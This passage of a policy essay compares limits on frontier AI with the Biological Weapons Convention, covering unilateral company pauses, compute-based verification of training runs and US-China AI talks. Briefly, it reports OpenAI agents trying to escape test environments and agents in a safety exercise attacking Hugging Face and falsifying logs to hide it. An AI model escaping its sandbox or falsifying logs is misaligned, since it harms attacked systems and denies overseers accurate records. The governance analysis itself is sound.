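| Anthropic delays use of new models in capability research | No | 14 days for each model | Announced on 30 November |

Nobody in 2026 permanently gave up a general capability. Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, the only open-ended one, requires it to give up some secrecy but does not limit what it can build.

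### What a company achieves by acting alone

Amodei's main argument for acting first is that others will copy, which he calls a "race to the top". In hiring, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. The commitment to evaluators supports his argument to some extent, because OpenAI made a similar one soon afterwards.

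The evidence is weaker for expensive steps. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but they did not match Anthropic's delay or its waiting period. Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had released a model that, by the company's account, beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The Soviet Union also praised disarmament while expanding its programme, though OpenAI, unlike the Soviet Union, has not hidden its continued development.

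A second benefit is credibility. Nixon gave up toxins partly because keeping them would have cast doubt on his broader promise to give up biological weapons. Similarly, a company that already follows a rule is easier to believe when it asks a government to impose that rule on everyone. Anthropic weakens this argument by waiting 14 days itself while asking for a rule that requires 60 to 90.

Unilateral steps can also give negotiators a starting point. OpenAI published its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considered them commercially sensitive. A lower score is better, and a model that predicts no better than an even choice among ten words scores ten. Companies could use such a number to define a common threshold. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal sets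 no first limit, names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty for violations. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it cannot separate dangerous skills from useful ones.

The case against one company stopping alone is that its rivals would continue and it would lose its influence over them. Amodei argues that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes it can be safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

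In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company that races in order to set a good example also makes others race. He notes that Amodei admits setting an example still works to some extent from second place. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The question matters because it separates two objections that are easily confused. Better verification could answer an objection to pausing alone, but not an objection to pausing at all. Nixon's position was clearer in 1969, when he gave up American biological weapons and endorsed a treaty to ban them in other countries too.

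Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not given the evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. Drug companies also cited intellectual property when they objected to biological weapons inspectors in the 1990s.

OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is the problem in the assurance game, where a developer may be willing to stop but not confident enough that others will. Competition law makes it harder for companies to solve this by agreeing among themselves. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation between laboratories. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*,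 Amodei wants governments to allow limited antitrust exemptions for safety. Fear of legal risk may therefore be part of the reason companies act alone.

### Could a state stop first?

A government can change the payoffs for every company under its law. In the worse version of the example, where racing alone is worth 4, a penalty of 2 for racing turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A company then needs to be 75 per cent confident that the others will stop before it does better by stopping too. A penalty above 5 makes stopping the better choice whatever the others do. Amodei similarly says that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance.

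American legislation would still be unilateral with respect to China. A waiting period of a few weeks or months would use up part of the American lead, which Amodei wants to protect by keeping export controls on chips. The risk is much smaller than that of stopping altogether, and a government could repeal the law if China pulled ahead. A complete and lasting American halt would be closer to the 1969 decision, but the president would have to believe that frontier AI was as little use to the country as its anthrax stockpile was then, and no major government appears to believe that.

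People who want a complete halt usually propose that states stop together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of states that would limit the size of training runs and curb risky research, while still allowing people to use today's safe applications. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the Convention with four other security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They also think any agreement on AI will probably need effective verification, because of the technology's potential strategic value. By contrast, American officials had accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons because they saw so little value in the weapons.

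### Giving up one dangerous capability

The comparison with 1969 works much better for a narrow capability, such as giving users practical help with biological weapons. An AI company earns almost nothing from this help and would suffer badly if a customer used it in an attack. The public finds such help as repugnant as it found the weapons themselves, and nobody at the company or among its investors is likely to defend it. A company that refuses to provide it loses few customers to a less careful competitor, so refusing resembles the first payoff example, in which stopping gains 2 whatever the rival does.

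Separation is still the hardest condition to meet, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions. OpenAI tightened its filters for dangerous requests when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Strict filters will sometimes block honest scientists, but loosening them may let an attacker get help. Like the Convention's members under Article I, the company has to judge purpose, but it often has only a few lines of text to go on.

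One company's refusal also protects the company more than the public. If four developers refuse and a fifth does not, an attacker can use the fifth. The United States had a comparable problem when the Soviet Union kept its programme. But only a few governments could then have built a large biological arsenal, whereas a single careless AI developer could serve a great many customers.

Cyber capabilities are less suited to this kind of renunciation. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, but the skill that lets an agent break into a system also lets it find flaws for others to repair. While OpenAI's agents were trying to escape their test environments that autumn, they helped to expose a dangerous bug in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software. A company that gave up the skill would lose a way to protect itself and others, so it has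 a stronger reason to restrict access than to renounce the skill.

A filter is also easier to reverse than the closure of Pine Bluff. The model behind it may still have the dangerous knowledge, and the company could remove the filter by changing its software. Someone who stole the model could try to do the same, which is one reason Anthropic gives for training sensitive models on isolated computers. To renounce the capability as the United States did in 1969, a developer would have to build a model that could not help with biological weapons even without a filter, and do the same for each successor.

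## Verifying limits on AI and the Convention's gaps

An AI developer willing to stop if its rivals stop needs a way to check that they have. The Convention's members have argued about verification for more than fifty years without agreeing on any checks. Some of the difficulty is specific to microbes, but much of it would arise with any technology that governments and companies want to keep secret.

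### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom limit their weapons, since a government can let inspectors check its compliance. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to allow enough access to deter cheating without making the inspected state much easier to defeat, and for some weapons no level of access does both.

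The two political scientists built a mathematical model in which one state could arm in secret and another rewards it for not doing so. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the reward deters secret arming when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The reward for compliance is worth at most *S*. *G* is the gain from getting the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort.

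If *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the right side is 9 and the left side is 4 + 16*τ*, so the chance of detection has to be at least 31 per cent. If satellites and spies would detect only 10 per cent of secret efforts, the agreement needs inspectors. But if the inspectors learn enough to let their own government win a war with few losses, that government may prefer the war to the agreement. The other state will expect this and keep the inspectors out.

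The model explains much of what happened in 1972. American officials thought a biological arsenal was nearly useless, so for them *G* was close to zero. If *G* is 4 in the example, the expected gain from cheating is 0.8 and the cost is 1, so the agreement holds even if nobody can detect a violation. The Soviet General Staff valued the weapons much more highly, and the treaty did not restrain it. Governments value frontier AI very highly, so an agreement to limit it would need a good chance of detecting violations. Inspectors would also visit sites that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.

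Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful interwar limits covered large warships, which spies could check without inspections. They also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This argument is less convincing, because it fits the late 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq was hiding the purpose of Al Hakam.

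### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

Vaynman also helped develop a second theory, which classifies technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and by how many uses they have in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will learn much that is unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits agreed | Warships: limits agreed, with governments relying on their own intelligence |
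| Military and civilian uses look alike | Production of nuclear material: states accepted inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: no limits agreed |

During negotiations on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States said it would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but found no way to prove this without exposing other secrets.

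As biotechnology spread through medicine, farming and industry after the 1950s, biology moved into the same category. The Convention is the only arms control agreement that governments have reached in that category, and they reached it by leaving out verification.

On this theory, AI belongs in the same category. The same chips and similar code can plan deliveries or an attack, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would see much else. But this forecast is mainly about military software. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian work alike, which would largely solve the problem of telling them apart. It would not solve the problem of how much else inspectors would see, because a large data centre may serve hundreds of customers.

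Political change can also permit an agreement that technology seems to rule out. Vaynman's latest book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary. Russia's acceptance of foreign visitors in 1992, months after the Soviet Union collapsed, fits that pattern.

### How visible is a training run?

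A developer might train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. It would need its own substation and a large cooling plant, and the developer would have to buy the chips from one of very few manufacturers. A government might disguise the site's purpose but could hardly hide the building, which makes the run far more like the Pine Bluff factory than a vial in a freezer.

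Better algorithms will make it easier to hide. If they become three times as efficient each year, the same result needs only one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times, which makes a large difference after three years:

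| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Chips for a 145-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 1.8 times | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | about 17,000 | 24 MW |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 5.3 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | about 670 | 0.9 MW |

Even that range may be too narrow for a forecast. Researchers infer the rate from past models, which also differed in size and training data. The trend could also slow, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

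A 5-megawatt site could fit inside a factory or an ordinary commercial data centre, though it would still be larger than the garage-sized germ factory that Mulley warned about in 1969. A patient violator could halve the number of chips by taking twice as long, and newer chips would do more work for the same power. But the violator has to obtain the better algorithms from published work or from its own experiments, which also use compute.

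The example also holds the level of capability fixed. After three years the hidden site would match a three-year-old model, while the leading developers would probably still be using enormous data centres. An agreement to slow the frontier could therefore remain checkable for longer than one to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. Once a model exists, anyone with access can copy the file onto a few drives, so inspectors would learn as little from counting copies as from counting vials.

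### Proposals for checking AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can study satellite pictures, customs data and electricity use on its own, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre, a chip factory or a developer's offices. Other methods depend on rules about the chips.

Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on large-scale training and use. It describes six layers of checks: one built into the chips, others that rely on separate devices attached to them, and others that rely on people. The aim is to make a violator have to defeat several layers at once, much as the VEREX experts had hoped to strengthen weak measures by combining them.

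| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and electricity records | A large undeclared data centre | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Chips already sold may lack them, and an owner may tamper with them |
| Devices on network cables | Thousands of chips working together on one task | Both sides must trust the device not to leak secrets |
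| Re-running samples of the work | A false description of a training run | Covers only the chips that inspectors know about |
| Power sensors | More computing than the owner declared | Gives only a rough total |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forged records | Somebody has to take the risk of talking |

Re-running samples is the most interesting of these because it could reduce the conflict between detection and secrecy. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's state and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved state, from which they cannot reconstruct the model. The inspectors later choose segments of the run at random. A secure computer that both sides have examined repeats those segments using the developer's data and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints. If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the inspectors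 test 300, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the test needs either exact repeatability or an agreed margin of error.

Power sensors would allow a material balance like the one UNSCOM drew up for growth medium in Iraq. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would subtract the declared work and idle time and ask about the rest. The original training run would use about 40 per cent of the year's total, which inspectors would find hard to miss. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, an equivalent run would use only about 1.5 per cent, and ordinary measurement errors could hide it, as a large vaccine industry could hide a few tonnes of medium.

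Inspectors enforcing limits on AI would have one advantage over those in biology, because they would have far fewer sites to check. In the earlier invented example, inspectors visited 5,000 sites, and less than 4 per cent of the ones they flagged were illicit. If only 200 data centres were large enough for a banned run and 2 of them were breaking the rules, about 29 per cent of the flagged sites would be illicit at the same error rates. This advantage too would shrink as smaller data centres became capable of a banned run.

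The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, also studied the problem in 2025 and judged that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many important agreements without speculative technology. That is encouraging, but several of the devices do not yet exist in a form tested against a determined government. The Soviet hosts at Biopreparat had months to prepare for their visitors, and a state hiding a training run could spend as long looking for a flaw in a sensor.

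Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much stricter limits. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the run in the example. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The limits are low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and the agreement would restrict research for the same reason. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which no satellite can find, so the plan depends on tracing chips from the factory and finding those already sold. A ban on research would be about as hard to check as the ban on weapons research that the Convention's negotiators dropped.

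Some of the strongest objections are political. A government that lets foreigners put monitoring features in its chips may suspect that those features could also be used to spy on it or switch the chips off. Few governments would accept that risk in military computers, but exempting those computers would leave an obvious place to hide prohibited work.

American export policy also complicates verification. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it built its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds in building its own advanced chips, features in American chips will reveal little about Chinese training, and China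 will have to accept similar features in its own chips under any agreement.

### Which of the Convention's gaps would recur

The Convention bans agents by purpose and quantity, and critics have complained ever since that inspectors cannot see a purpose. A limit on compute avoids this problem because it restricts something measurable, whatever the developer's purpose. But it would ban some harmless large models and miss a small one trained on dangerous biological data. Users can also adapt a finished model with far less compute than it took to train. An agreement about misuse would therefore also need a rule about purpose, which would be hard to verify for the models that worry biologists most.

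Defensive research would be at least as hard to define. Testers have to try to make a model help them break into a hospital's computers to find out whether it could, often with its safeguards switched off. A state could build a cyber weapon and call the work an evaluation, much as Nixon's directive left room for research into "offensive aspects". The tests themselves can also do harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

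Governments could require developers to register such tests in advance and keep records that neither the testers nor the model can alter. Detailed results would have to stay secret because they would show which systems a model can break into and therefore need repair. Mahley made the same point about biodefence.

Trade secrets would be a bigger obstacle to verification in AI than they were in biology. A visitor to a vaccine plant might pick up some useful hints, but someone who copied a leading model would have the finished product. AI developers therefore have stronger reasons than Pfizer did to keep inspectors at a distance. However, a computer can sometimes confirm a fact about secret data without revealing the data, and inspectors have no equivalent method for a fermenter.

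No international body inspects AI, and the nearest substitutes are domestic. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

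An auditor with full access could learn far more than the Convention's support unit. But since the accord has no legal force, a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement. The auditor's usefulness will also depend on who appoints it, what it may examine and whether it can publish a bad result. China would have no reason to trust an auditor working for an American company under American supervision. A treaty would need inspectors that both governments accept, although they could start from the auditors' records, as nuclear inspectors start from a state's own accounts.

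An agreement between the United States and China could avoid the Security Council veto by letting each side judge the evidence for itself and withdraw if it found a breach. Sensors that report continuously would supply evidence without a vote to send an investigator. Each side could still refuse access to a suspicious building, but the refusal would have an immediate consequence if the other side then stopped complying. If many states joined and sent their complaints to the Security Council, the United States and China could block investigations of themselves, as they can under the Convention. Deciding everything by consensus would also let one member delay new rules, as Russia has done in Geneva, which would be a problem because AI rules would need frequent revision.

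Postponing verification would do the most damage. The Convention's members left it for later and still have none, but the delay has not made their task much harder, since a vial was as easy to hide in 1972 as it is today. With AI, each year of delay would let a violator use fewer chips, because algorithms are improving. If they kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about two. The trend may well not last that long, but a government that wants to detect violations by the size of data centres has to install its sensors while a violation still requires a large one.

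### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are not negotiating limits on AI training. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, they announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government uses "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position on the wording.

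The missing details matter more than the disagreement about the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

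The channel would work much like the Convention's confidence-building measures, since each government would decide what to report and nobody would check the reports. If an American company's AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a prompt call might still persuade Beijing that it was not an act of war, provided Beijing believed the caller. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow.

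Bessent described slightly larger aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, and it would help later inspectors if both countries defined dangerous capabilities the same way.

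Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. China's Xinhua news agency gave a broader, vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

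This understanding limits how armed forces behave but not what they build. It is easier to accept because neither side has to open a data centre to inspectors, but it is also almost impossible to check in advance. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, and a foreign government could learn how much he decided only by examining the command system, which is among the last things any state would show an inspector. A violation would probably come to light only after an attack, if at all.

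In the same week as the summit, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.
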